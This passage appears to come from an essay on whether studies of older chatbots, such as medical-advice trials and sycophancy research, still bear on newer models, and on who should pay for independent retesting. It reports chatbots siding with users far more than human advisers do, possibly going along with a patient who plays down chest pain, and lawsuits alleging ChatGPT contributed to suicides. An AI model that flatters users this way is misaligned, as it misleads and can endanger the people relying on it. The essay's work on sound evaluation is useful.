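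Axios reports that OpenAI faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and psychological injuries. A company facing such a lawsuit might reply that it has since replaced the model. The replacement has no bearing on whether the old model caused harm. The claim is about the past, so the second premise is false. The objection becomes relevant only if someone cites the case as proof that the current model is dangerous.

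Gringras and Salahshoor give a hypothetical example in which a team in 2026 tests GPT-4o mini with no reasoning, tools or web search, and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. The objection that the model is old would hold even if the paper came out the next day, because much better models were available when the team ran its tests. The team could fix this by limiting its claim to GPT-4o mini with those settings, which would still be useful to anyone who runs a cheap chatbot built the same way.

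A journalist writes that a new OpenAI model takes users' side more often than people do, without having tested it, and cites Cheng and colleagues' result for GPT-4o and GPT-5. Because that study tested older models, the journalist can't quote its 91% figure for the new one. But the behaviour persisted across at least one change of generation, and the gap between models and human advisers was very large, so the journalist can reasonably expect the new model to side with users too. The journalist should present this as an expectation and drop it if OpenAI shows that it changed how the model gives personal advice.

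### Who should do the retesting

Anyone who makes a claim about current models should have evidence about them. This applies to a researcher who writes that chatbots give bad medical advice and to a company that replies that its new chatbots give good advice. If neither has tested the current model with users, readers can draw conclusions only about the old one.

If a developer wants people to disregard a study because it tested an old model, the developer should pay to repeat the study on the new one. The developer knows what it changed, has the new model before anyone else and earns money from it. Mahdi compares the testing he wants for medical chatbots to clinical trials of new medicines, which manufacturers normally pay for.

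Repeating a study would often cost little for a large company. Bean and colleagues paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, about £2,900 in total, and collected the data in less than eight weeks. Staff, software and recruitment fees cost more, but the scenarios and lists of correct answers already exist. OpenAI could have paid to repeat the trial with its current model, which would have been far better evidence than a figure for how often that model asks questions.

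The developer should not evaluate its own model. An independent team could recruit the participants, grade the answers and publish the results whatever they are, while the developer supplies the money and early access to the model. Without that money and access, outsiders may struggle to do the work at all. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) reports an attempt to measure sycophancy in health chatbots that ran into five obstacles, including the difficulty of simulating realistic users and the instability of the systems over time. Sycophancy may appear only after several messages, for instance when a patient keeps playing down chest pain, so a few fixed questions could miss it.

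Researchers have a smaller duty to make the retest possible. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for papers that test language models. Its three core items are the exact version of the model, the kind of model the claim is meant to cover, and whether reasoning was on. Reporting these takes about two sentences. The test date is on the checklist but isn't a core item, although a separate version of the rules makes it essential. It should be essential, because without it readers can't tell which better models were available at the time.

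Critics should name the difference they think matters and describe a result that would prove them wrong. For the Oxford trial, a critic might predict that people using a current version of ChatGPT would name a relevant condition more often than people using a search engine. If the developer neither runs such a test nor helps anyone else run it, the old study remains the best evidence about how people fare with its chatbot. Anyone who cites the study should give the model's name and the date, and the developer should not claim that users now do better.
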